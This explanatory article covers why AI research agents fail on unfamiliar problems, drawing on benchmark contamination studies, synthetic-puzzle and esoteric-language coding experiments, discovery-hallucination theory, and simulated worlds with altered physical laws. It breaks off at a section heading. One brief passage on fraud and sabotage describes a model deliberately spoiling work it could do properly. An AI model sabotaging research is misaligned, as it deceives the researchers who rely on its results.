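# Out-of-distribution failure in AI-generated research on unfamiliar problems

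## What makes a research problem unfamiliar to an AI model

Out-of-distribution failure is the tendency of a machine-learning model to give wrong or useless answers to problems unlike those in its training data. A model's training distribution is the range of problems, methods and texts it learned from, and how often each appeared. A problem is out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, if the training data contains few or no problems like it, or if its rules contradict that data.

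AI models now write research papers, run experiments and propose safety methods for other AI models. Research aims to find out what isn't yet known, but models learn from what people have already written. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) see this as a basic mismatch. They expect AI agents to do best on standard benchmarks and conventional experiments, and worst on the novel core of a paper, where an agent tends to fall back on a recognisable design from the literature. They base this on how models learn and support it only indirectly, with workplace studies in which AI helped most on standardised tasks. A paper that uses such a design can look like good research, with a sensible method and a fluent discussion, and still not answer its question.

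### How a language model becomes a research agent

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. During pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI by a large group of experts, says this process uses billions or trillions of training examples and takes weeks or months. The weights come to encode whatever patterns help predict the text, without anyone entering facts or skills by hand. A topic that fills millions of pages shapes the weights far more than a topic that fills only a few.

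In post-training, the next stage, developers may train the model further on chosen examples and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic test of the answer. For most other writing, it comes from human preferences, usually through a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer from examples of their past choices.

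Preference training of this kind mostly shifts probability among answers the model could already give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, derives the formula for the classic method, which rewards good answers but penalizes drift from the starting model. In the ideal case, the new probability of answer y to question x is the old probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled, where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the starting model would almost never produce therefore stays rare unless its reward is very large.

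The reward model also has its own training distribution. If raters preferred detailed answers because the short ones left out important caveats, the reward model may treat length as a sign of quality, and the language model then learns to write long answers.

A model by itself takes in text and puts out text. To do research it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, files and a working loop. A harness has four necessary parts, as de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines it:

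- a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation
- an interface to tools
- some management of what enters the model's limited working text
- at least one control that does not rely on the model's obedience

The choice of harness matters for any test because developers now post-train frontier models with particular harnesses in the loop. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that this makes the harness part of the agent's effective behaviour. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together.

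A research agent is a language model that plans, runs code, reads results and writes them up over many steps. A well-known example is The AI Scientist, the system in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). It generates ideas, searches the literature and discards any idea too close to published work. Because models learn from published work, this filter also removes the ideas closest to what they were trained on. The system then runs the experiments, keeps notes in the style of a laboratory journal, and writes a conference-style paper, which it sends to an automated reviewer. Other systems work for longer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists one in computational physics that went from literature search to manuscript over six days.

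### Changed inputs and changed rules

Distribution shift has two basic forms. How often each kind of problem comes up can differ between training and use, and so can the rule that links problems to answers. If x is a problem and y is its answer, the first is written P(x) and the second P(y|x), read "the probability of y given x".

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Shi, Xu and Hu (2025) discuss an example from drug research at length in *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics*. A model learns to use gene activity to predict how laboratory-grown cancer cells will respond to a drug, and doctors then want predictions for patients' tumours. The patterns of gene activity differ, so P(x) has changed. Calling this covariate shift assumes that the same pattern would mean the same response in a dish and in a body, and researchers need to check that assumption. *From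 Approximation to Emergence* describes failure to check the part assumed to be stable as the most common mistake in the field.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input can have a different correct label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a label whose definition changes as knowledge grows. This happened in astronomy in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Pluto's orbit and mass stayed the same, but a classifier trained on older textbooks would now label it incorrectly.

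Concept shift is the harder of the two to notice. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports an experiment on models for tabular data in which researchers shuffled the correct labels of the test cases and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy collapsed, but a detector that examined only the inputs stayed at its baseline. On one dataset the detector scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, but only because the sampling procedure had also slightly altered the inputs. In principle, no detector of this type can identify a change that leaves the inputs the same. A research problem can likewise look ordinary but follow a rule that is new to the model, and only outcomes, such as a failed prediction, can reveal this.

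Language models cope with mild covariate shift thanks to their broad training, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), but their performance can drop abruptly when the shift is severe, as with highly specialised jargon. In the most extreme case, the training data contain no examples from an entire region of problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that nothing can then guarantee a low error. Suppose two worlds agree on every training case but have opposite answers throughout that region. A learner that sees only the training data produces the same model in both worlds, so the model must be wrong in at least one. This does not mean that a model will fail on new problems, since they usually share some structure with old ones.

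### Three kinds of unfamiliar research problem

Some research problems contradict what the model learned, which is a form of concept shift. For example, gravity in a simulation might fall off with the cube of distance. A model trained on thousands of textbooks that state the inverse-square law starts with a strong prior, an expectation it has before seeing any evidence from the problem. Plentiful training data is harmful in this case because it reinforces the wrong expectation.

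Other problems combine known parts in a new way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reduces this to operations on four-letter strings. One operation replaces each letter with the letter thirteen places later in the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. Applying the first to APPL gives NCCY, and applying the second to that gives CCYN. This lets the researchers grade exactly how far a test is from training. A test may repeat a trained operation, combine trained operations, include an operation absent from training, or consist entirely of such operations. Real research has no comparable measure, though much of it also recombines known parts, as when someone applies a statistical method from genetics to linguistics.

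Finally, there are problems that nobody has solved. The training data may cover the subject thoroughly but lack both the answer and any record of which approach works. Some open problems are much further from the training distribution than others. One may yield to a chain of known techniques that no one had the patience to try. Some are within reach of AI, which solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026.

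### Length and checkability

Unfamiliarity is different from the length of the work, though people often confuse the two. Rebuilding a standard experiment from a well-documented paper may take days and contain nothing new. A model that does this easily may still fail to predict a single collision under an altered law of motion, a task that takes a minute. Length also causes failures, because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time.

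A problem can be unfamiliar to a model because of its complexity, even when the method it needs is familiar. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests built from templates, includes problems that need a familiar method but are more complex than any training example.

Checkability is another separate property. A problem is checkable if someone can reliably test a proposed answer, for example with a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a formal proof) or a measured score. An open-ended question is a research question with no reference answer and no single score to improve, such as why a training method makes models more truthful.

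A weak model can achieve more when its attempts can be checked reliably. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1 per cent and 500 attempts, that is about 99 per cent. But somebody must be able to pick out the right attempt, and the attempts must not all share one mistake. On unfamiliar problems, the attempts may not be independent, since a wrong learned prior can push them all the same way. On open-ended questions, there is also often no easy way to identify the right attempt. Feng and Liu observe that auditing an experiment for subtle bugs takes the same expertise as building it.

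### Why unfamiliarity is hard to measure

The obvious way to tell whether a problem is unfamiliar to a model is to search its training data, but outsiders cannot do this for most leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers' disclosure of training data as limited and inconsistent, partly because companies protect trade secrets. Even with access, the amount of text makes it difficult to define what lies outside the data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem on a small scale by training a model from scratch on simple machine-written stories with essentially no typing errors, then adding typos in controlled amounts. The typos are certain to be new to that model, but no one can be sure that a research question is new to a commercial model.

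Test problems also leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) names four routes:

- Web scrapers collect the test files themselves.
- Blog posts and teaching materials repeat the problems with solutions.
- Collections of questions and answers for post-training include similar items.
- Some developers add test items on purpose to raise their scores.

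Publishing a fresh test helps only for a while. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people soon copy it across code repositories and forums.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real bug reports. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which one model prompted three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases, and one needed only the task's identification number. The audit shows that the models had been exposed to certain tasks, but it does not measure how much of any score came from memory.

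Filtering out exact copies would not fix this. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that share the logic of a test problem in different words. They found at least one for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a competitive-programming test, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python. The best standard filter removed 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

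The team then trained models on artificial duplicates of this kind, at their estimated natural rate of 4 items in 10,000. Scores on a test of reasoning about short stories rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, even on questions with no duplicate in the training set. Scores on related tests mostly did not rise in the team's main experiments. That comparison is weak for the story test, because Olmo 3 started near chance on the related test. The rise alone makes a good score on a public test poor evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar problems.

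Researchers therefore rely on three substitutes. The first is problems newer than the training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, mentions competition problems released after a model's training cut-off. The model cannot have trained on those problems, but it may have trained on older versions worded differently. The second is unpublished questions. OpenAI favours privately written tasks but concedes that writing and grading them takes a lot of expert labour. A private question may also be quite conventional. The third is simulated worlds whose laws have been altered or made up, so the model cannot simply recall the answer. These give the strongest assurance that the rule is new, but they are less realistic. The three substitutes measure different things, and a model may do well on recent competition problems but badly under altered physics.

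### Fraud, sabotage and ordinary error

Bad AI-generated research can also result from fraud, sabotage or ordinary factual error. Fraud requires someone who means to deceive, such as an author who has a model make up data. In sabotage, the model could do the work properly but spoils it on purpose. Out-of-distribution failure is unintentional and happens when patterns that worked on familiar problems give poor results on an unfamiliar one. Ordinary factual error happens on familiar problems, as when a model invents a citation in a field with thousands of real ones. Feng and Liu therefore treat hallucination and brittleness on novel tasks as separate limitations.

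Papers that fail because the problem is unfamiliar may look much like papers that fail for other reasons. One way to separate the causes is to give the model the same problem under familiar rules, keeping the length and format unchanged. Errors that disappear were probably caused by unfamiliarity, while any invented citations that remain have another cause. This test is less useful for ruling out sabotage, because a model that spoils its work on purpose could do so on either version.

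## Why learned patterns fail on problems unlike the training data

Outsiders cannot inspect most commercial models' training data, so some of the clearest evidence comes from models trained entirely on data that researchers made themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* used this approach in August 2025 to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The team trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights on the letter-string puzzles described earlier, whose two operations replace every letter or shift the string by one place. They then changed the tasks, lengths and formats separately.

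### Patterns that do not extend

Two operations applied in sequence give four possible ordered pairs. When the test used the same pairs as training, the models got every step and every answer right. When a model was trained on three pairs and tested on the fourth, only 0.01 per cent of its solutions were fully correct, although it had practised both operations.

One model had trained only on problems that replace each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet and then shift the letters' positions. A test asked it to replace the letters of HUSP twice. The correct answer is HUSP, because the second replacement reverses the first. The model correctly wrote UHFC as the first step, but then followed the routine from training and shifted the letters instead of replacing them again, which gave HFCU.

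A model could also write correct steps but give a wrong answer, or the reverse. In the three-pairs experiment, the intermediate steps were always right, but the final answers almost never were. Another model was trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the reverse. The order doesn't affect the final string, so all its answers were right even though all its steps were wrong.

Changing the length had similar effects. A model trained only on four-letter strings solved none of the puzzles with three or five letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, it returned a four-letter answer.

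The team also fine-tuned two larger pre-trained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the puzzles. Both scored 100 per cent on the kinds of puzzle they had trained on. On new combinations of trained operations, LLaMA3-8B fell to 8.52 per cent and Qwen3-14B to 0.01 per cent. Both scored 0 per cent when the puzzle included an operation absent from training. After training on two-step puzzles, neither solved any one-step puzzles, and the better of the two solved 0.26 per cent of three-step puzzles. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the questions at a rate of 5 per cent cut their scores to 32.30 and 9.96 per cent.

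The zero scores are less informative than they look. Each question names its operations by labels such as F2 without defining them, so a model that wasn't trained on F2 can't work out what it does, and neither could a person. The drop on new combinations is better evidence because the training data included both of the operations being combined.

Even that result has limited reach. The fine-tuning settings imply about three million examples, counting repeats, all in one rigid format. Such training may teach a model to ignore its other abilities. The gaps were also easy to fill. A model quickly learned to solve the missing kind of puzzle when about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples were of that kind. The paper calls such fine-tuning a patch because it only enlarges the range of familiar puzzles. But a frontier model's training data contains a few examples of a great many things, so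 it may leave far fewer such gaps.

The paper also shows that the expected loss on new problems is at most the training loss, plus 2BΔ, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. B is the largest possible loss on one problem. Δ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to the same set of problems. With B = 1 and Δ = 0.3, the change of problems can increase the loss by as much as 0.6. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the 2BΔ term alone reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so the limit is useless. Because this is only an upper limit, a large Δ doesn't imply that a model will fail on unfamiliar problems.

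### The same programming problems in familiar and obscure languages

For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems to test frontier models without retraining them, varying only the language of the solution. Five models attempted the problems in Python and JavaScript, and then in five esoteric languages, which are designed to be strange. A Brainfuck program uses eight symbols to move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. All five languages can in principle express any algorithm that Python can.

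These languages are also rare. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck, 125 as Whitespace and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In each of five esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2 per cent when given the language's documentation, even when it could see its program's output and revise it up to five times. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average by 0.8 percentage points. In Brainfuck and in Befunge-98, where the program is a two-dimensional grid, the programs were usually valid but did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, Shakespeare and Unlambda, most attempts failed before the program could start. Models put visible characters into Whitespace programs even when the prompt forbade them.

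Rarity may not be the whole explanation, since people find these languages hard too. Sharma and Chopra point out that models do well on much harder problems in mathematics, but they concede that proving rarity is the cause would require inventing a language of matched difficulty and controlling how much of it appears in the training data. The scores also don't consistently rise with their counts of tagged projects. The best results came in Befunge-98, which has only 86 such projects, far fewer than Brainfuck.

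A June 2026 follow-up from the same laboratory changes how these scores should be read. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages. Each agent had a workspace that kept its files between problems, unlimited test runs, and up to three submissions per problem to a hidden set of tests. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, had scored at most 11.2 per cent in the earlier study. It now averaged 99.7 per cent, and its score in Whitespace rose from 0 to 100 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9 per cent.

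The strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language directly. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, and this passed every test. In Python, the agent could name memory cells and reuse code, which Brainfuck does not allow.

When the researchers banned this method and the agents had to write Brainfuck directly, GPT-5.4 fell from solving 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. With the method, GPT-5.4 did about as well using JavaScript or Rust as Python, so the agents had succeeded by turning an unfamiliar problem into one they could work on in a familiar language.

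Weaker agents did much worse with the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7 per cent and Kimi K2.5 11.3 per cent, although all six agents score within 6.6 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified. The team tried to help three of the agents with two versions of the prompt. One described the generator strategy in words, and the other also supplied working helper code but no solutions. The table gives the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80.

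| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini evidently could use the strategy but could not write the code it required. Haiku could do little even when it had the code.

The objection that small or narrowly tuned models are weak evidence about frontier ones is largely right for this type of task. A frontier agent that knew the rules of the letter puzzles could solve them with a few lines of Python. But the coding tasks came with complete rules, an interpreter that immediately showed what a program did, and a reliable test of the result. Many research questions have none of these. Sharma and colleagues also do not claim that the languages were truly new to the models, whose training data they could not see.

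### Discovery and false statements

Some errors may be unavoidable for a model that generates anything new. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue this mathematically in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, extending a 2024 theory by Kalai and Vempala of why language models hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently.

The theory starts from monofacts, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses these single appearances to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of training documents contain a fact found in no other document, about 20 per cent of further documents from the same source will contain a fact new to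 the model.

Now suppose that the model is calibrated. In this theory, that means the probability it gives to a statement matches the average frequency, in the source of the training data, of the statements it rates as similarly likely. Such a model must spend roughly 20 per cent of its output on statements it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala conclude that nearly all of these will be false, given four assumptions:

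- Each document contains one statement.
- Every statement in the training data is true.
- Possible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

These assumptions make discovery almost impossible, because nothing distinguishes a true statement from the countless false ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore drop the last assumption for the more plausible unseen statements, which they call the frontier. Chemistry, for example, makes some untested compounds much more plausible than others. Given the training data, each frontier statement has a probability of being true between α and β, where 0 < α ≤ β < 1. The last assumption still applies to the remaining unseen statements, which are arbitrary guesses.

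Let D be the expected share of the model's output that consists of true frontier statements, and F the share that consists of false ones. The discovery-hallucination exchange rate is then:

α / (1 − α) ≤ D / F ≤ β / (1 − β)

The ratio D / F equals γ / (1 − γ), where γ is the average probability that a frontier statement is true, weighted by how often the model produces each statement.

Suppose each frontier statement in some field has a 10 to 40 per cent chance of being true, so α = 0.1 and β = 0.4. The model makes at least 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 discoveries per falsehood, and at most 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67. If half its frontier output has a 10 per cent chance and the other half a 40 per cent chance, γ is 0.25, which gives one discovery for every three falsehoods.

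Two further results limit the number of discoveries. Each holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

D ≤ β (μ + ε + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N))

D ≥ α (1 − ρ) (μ − ε − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / N))

The new symbols have these meanings:

- μ is the monofact rate, the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of training documents.
- ε is the calibration error, the distance between the model's probabilities and calibrated ones.
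- N is the number of training documents.
- δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails.
- ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that are arbitrary guesses from outside the frontier.
- m measures how rare true statements are among the arbitrary ones, and a larger m means they are rarer.

Both results also require that the groups used to measure calibration never mix frontier statements with ones from the training data.

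With μ = 0.2, ε = 0.05, N = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05, ρ = 0.3, m = 20, and α and β as before, the upper limit is 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.05 + 0.0035), or about 0.10. The lower limit is 0.1 × 0.7 × (0.2 − 0.05 − 0.0054), or about 0.01, because the term with m is negligible. Between 1 and 10 per cent of the model's output should therefore be discoveries. If it reaches 10 per cent, the exchange rate implies that at least another 15 per cent will be false frontier statements.

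The exchange rate is a weaker result than its name suggests, because it follows almost directly from the definition of the frontier. If the evidence gives each statement in a set a 25 per cent chance of being true, then on average three quarters will be false, whether a person or a model asserts them all. The formula also counts what a model generates, including falsehoods that a reliable check could remove before anyone relies on them. Its probabilities depend only on the training data, but an agent can run an experiment and gain evidence that may settle the question. Nobody knows α and β for a real field, so the formula cannot yet predict how many of an agent's claims will be wrong.

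The experiments tested a different prediction, that more monofacts in training lead to more discoveries. In materials science, a monofact was a set of chemical elements that appeared in only one training example. The team fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on datasets with monofact rates from 0 to 100 per cent. The model received a set of elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure with the elements hidden, and had to name the exact material. The test materials first appeared in a database snapshot ten months newer than the training data.

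Both models made more discoveries as the monofact rate rose, and the same pattern appeared in a second task about editing DNA sequences. The share of test materials that gpt-oss-20b named correctly at least once in 16 tries rose from 21.3 to 27.8 per cent. The benefit disappeared when the model was trained on the same data three or five times, which made it less well calibrated at high monofact rates.

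Discoveries and falsehoods rose together only on unseen materials from the same snapshot as the training data. On the newer materials, 98 to 99 per cent of the model's output was new to it at every monofact rate, and a higher rate led to more discoveries and fewer falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that their limits describe the source of the training data and need not hold after a shift, so the theory gives the least guidance on the least familiar problems. The scoring also somewhat understates the models' performance, because it counts any material other than the recorded one as wrong, even if it would satisfy the request.

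### What the scientific record leaves out

The theory treats training data as a collection of true statements. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) stresses that researchers also rely on knowledge that seldom gets into print. Journals favour conclusions over the process that led to them, and positive results over negative ones. A model trained on published papers learns only from what passes this selection, and more papers of the same kind would not fill the gaps.

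Some of the missing knowledge is tacit, meaning experienced people have it but rarely write it down. Bisht and colleagues give examples from the search for solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid in lithium batteries. Specialists know which published recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products, and which conductivity readings come from the shape of the sample rather than the material. They may also know that several groups tried a family of compounds and quietly gave up on it. Without this knowledge, a model might recommend that family as a promising new direction.

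Mathematics has a similar gap. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 Pro on the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by Paul Erdős. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), a report on four attempts at autonomous research, quotes their observation that models are often "overly confident in the power of existing methods". Sawhney and Sellke attribute this to the negative space of mathematics, their term for what mathematicians do not systematically record, such as why a problem is out of reach or why the obvious strategy fails. A model therefore sees many proofs in which a technique works and few accounts of where it fails. This explanation is plausible, but it is an expert impression from one project, and no experiment has yet tested it by adding the missing accounts to a model's training data.

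Bisht and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Strieth-Kalthoff and others trained models to predict how well chemical reactions would work. Even with 37,000 to 190,000 published reactions of each type, the correlation between predictions and results stayed below 0.5. When the team skewed data from systematic experiments towards successes, to mimic the published record, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.49. A few thousand varied examples, including failures, improved predictions more than 100,000 examples that were similar to each other.

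Negative examples seem to help most when a model has few successes to learn from. In a 2025 study by Toniato and others, also described by Bisht and colleagues, a reaction model started at 52.9 per cent accuracy on one family of reactions. Ordinary fine-tuning on 22 successful reactions raised accuracy to 54.9 per cent, while reinforcement learning on the same 22 plus 748 negative examples raised it to 58.6 per cent. With 220 successes, ordinary fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning. The negative examples were synthetic, so the study provides little evidence about the value of real laboratory failures. All these models were specialised predictors, and whether records of failure would improve a general research agent remains untested.

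An agent can make up for part of the missing record of what doesn't work by learning from its own failures. A proof checker rejects a bad step within seconds, and the agent can keep the error message and try something else. For this reason, Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences and accept that AI can make discoveries autonomously in mathematics. In materials science, they note, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a rough indication of stability, and trying to make the material can take months. An agent there can't quickly build its own record of failures.

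They also expect models to resist evidence that contradicts the literature. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which crystallographers considered impossible. He later won a Nobel Prize for discovering quasicrystals. They argue that a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have dismissed the pattern. That is a guess, and many human scientists dismissed the pattern too. Experiments with altered physical laws can test this resistance directly.

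### Preference training and the range of answers

Bisht and colleagues also blame post-training. People who rate a model's output tend to favour answers that are familiar and fit their beliefs, so preference training should move the model towards the consensus. The formula for preference training given earlier shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to propose a conventional idea and an unusual one, and the conventional idea's reward exceeds the other's by twice the strength of the penalty for drift. Training multiplies the odds in favour of the conventional idea by e², about 7.4, so the model then proposes it 88 per cent of the time.

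As evidence that this happens, they cite a 2023 study by Kirk and others, which found that preference training reduced the variety of a model's answers. In their own experiment, they gave twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI 102 papers in materials science and biology, and had each model propose a new hypothesis ten times for every paper. They then measured how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means the same.

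Asking several models instead of one added little variety to the hypotheses. For the materials papers, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, and answers from different companies' models had 0.64. The figures for biology were 0.76 and 0.69. Hypotheses about different papers scored only 0.39 and 0.30, so the measure does distinguish between different ideas. Ten answers about a materials paper contained an estimated 2.9 distinct ideas when they all came from one model, and 3.6 when each came from a different model.

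This is good evidence that the models converge, but weak evidence of why. All twelve probably learned from much of the same public text, which could produce the same result without any preference training. The prompt also asked for a hypothesis based on a gap or open question in the paper, which narrows the choice for anyone. Scientists given the same instructions might have converged too, but the experiment had no human comparison. A direct test would give the same prompts to one model before and after preference training. Four of the twelve models have openly available weights, but the experiment compared only finished models.

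## Experiments in invented worlds where textbook knowledge is wrong

Suppose a research agent receives a table of an orbiting body's positions and reports that the force on the body falls with the square of its distance. It may have worked this out from the table, or recognised an orbit and recalled Newton's law. Newly generated data can't settle which, because the agent could still answer correctly by recalling a law that is more than 300 years old.

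Changing a physical law can show whether an agent is recalling the law or inferring it from data. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) pairs ordinary worlds with altered twins. In one twin, the force falls with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. The task and the layout of the data stay the same, and the prompt never mentions gravity. An agent that relies on recall will report 2, while one that works from the data can find 2.3. An inverse-square orbit closes on itself, but under the altered law, the point of closest approach in a nearly circular orbit moves round by about 70 degrees per orbit.

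Chauhan describes the conflict between recall and data with Bayes' rule. Call the familiar law F, the altered law T and the data D. Written as odds, the rule is:

P(T | D) / P(F | D) = [P(D | T) / P(D | F)] × [P(T) / P(F)]

The final fraction is the learned prior, and the one before it measures how strongly the data favour the altered law. Suppose a model initially treats the familiar law as 1,000 times as likely as the altered one, and each independent observation is twice as probable under the altered law. The familiar law is still more likely after nine observations (a factor of 512), but the altered law becomes slightly more likely after ten (a factor of 1,024).

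An agent can therefore miss the altered law because it never gathers observations that favour T, or because its prior outweighs them. It can also miss the law because it never generates T as a hypothesis, a failure the formula leaves out. Researchers can't read these probabilities out of a language model, so they vary the law and examine the agent's answer.

### How far scores fall when the law changes

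*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest comparison. It builds pairs of simulated worlds from 20 classic laws and from 24 relations in papers published after the models' reported training cut-offs. The two worlds in a pair have the same inputs, outputs and experimental limits but different underlying equations. The alterations change exponents or coefficients, or add terms, while keeping the units consistent.

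The agents worked in three setups: with no data, with the results of four preset experiments, or with the freedom to choose experiments one at a time. They then submitted a formula, an explanation and the conditions under which the formula holds. The team counted a formula as accurate if all its predictions for hidden inputs fell within a set tolerance, and as exact if it also matched the true expression.

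The table shows results for six of the nine models on the classic laws. The models chose their own experiments and were given no candidate formulas. The figures are percentages of runs.

| Model | Accurate, original law | Accurate, altered law | Exact, original law | Exact, altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 95.0 | 63.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3 | 85.0 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
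| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.0 | 35.0 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0 | 28.3 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 48.3 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 |

When the laws are altered, the strongest model's accuracy falls by 5 points, and the weakest model in the table loses most of its accuracy. The share of exact formulas falls almost to zero for every model, though much of that drop probably comes from how well the models remember the original laws. With no data, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the exact formula for 36.7 per cent of the unaltered classic laws but for none of the relations from new papers. When it could run experiments, altering the relations from new papers lowered its share of exact formulas only slightly, from 19.4 per cent in original worlds to 16.7 per cent in altered ones.

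That comparison is rough, because the two collections alter the laws in different ways. Requiring the exact formula is also a strict standard, because the simulator rounds its measurements and several formulas may agree within the tolerance over the permitted range. Zhao and colleagues found that strong models tend to fit polynomials, which can predict well inside that range without having the form of the real law.

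The drop in accuracy was much larger with four preset experiments. GPT-6 Astra was accurate in every original classic world but in only 20 per cent of the altered ones. Four measurements may be enough to fix the coefficients of a formula the model already knows, but they are much less informative about a formula it has to invent. The drop is therefore partly due to a shortage of information, which would make the task harder for a person too.

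Arbitrary changes to a law may also produce equations that no scientist would have reason to consider. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tried to avoid this. They collected 118 research problems from six disciplines, each with real data and published formulas. AI agents proposed variations on a published formula that still satisfied the physical constraints of the problem. For example, a variation on a law of earthquake shaking might add a term for energy lost as the waves travel. The team built a simulator around each chosen variation, and 14 models queried it to find the hidden law.

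The clearest case is the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light absorbed by a solution to its concentration and the distance the light travels through it. All 14 models recovered the published form, but none recovered the full hidden law. Across all the problems, GPT-6 found the full law 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini never did.

Huang and colleagues also asked each model to write the published formula given only a description of the inputs and outputs. All 14 models could do this for 11 of the problems, and none could for 46. In the simulators, the models recovered the published form in 92 per cent of runs on the 11 problems and 61 per cent on the 46. They recovered the full law in only 12 to 13 per cent of runs, however well they remembered the published formula. If attachment to a remembered formula were the main obstacle, the best-remembered problems should have had the worst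 results. But memory may have helped the models find the base of the formula and hindered their search for new terms, and these effects could cancel out. The team did not run the unaltered formulas in the same simulators, so the gap between recovering the published form and recovering the full law is the closest the study comes to measuring the drop in performance.

Chauhan's own experiment is too incomplete to compare performance in ordinary and altered worlds. Chauhan planned 60 runs of a Claude Code agent, half in each kind of world, but only 22 had produced a graded result, and only two of those were in ordinary worlds. The agent predicted accurately and found the right law in both ordinary runs. In the 20 altered runs, it predicted accurately in 8 and found the right law in 5. One of the six types of world also had a flaw, an unintended conserved quantity that the agent kept finding.

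### Learning rules that contradict the manual

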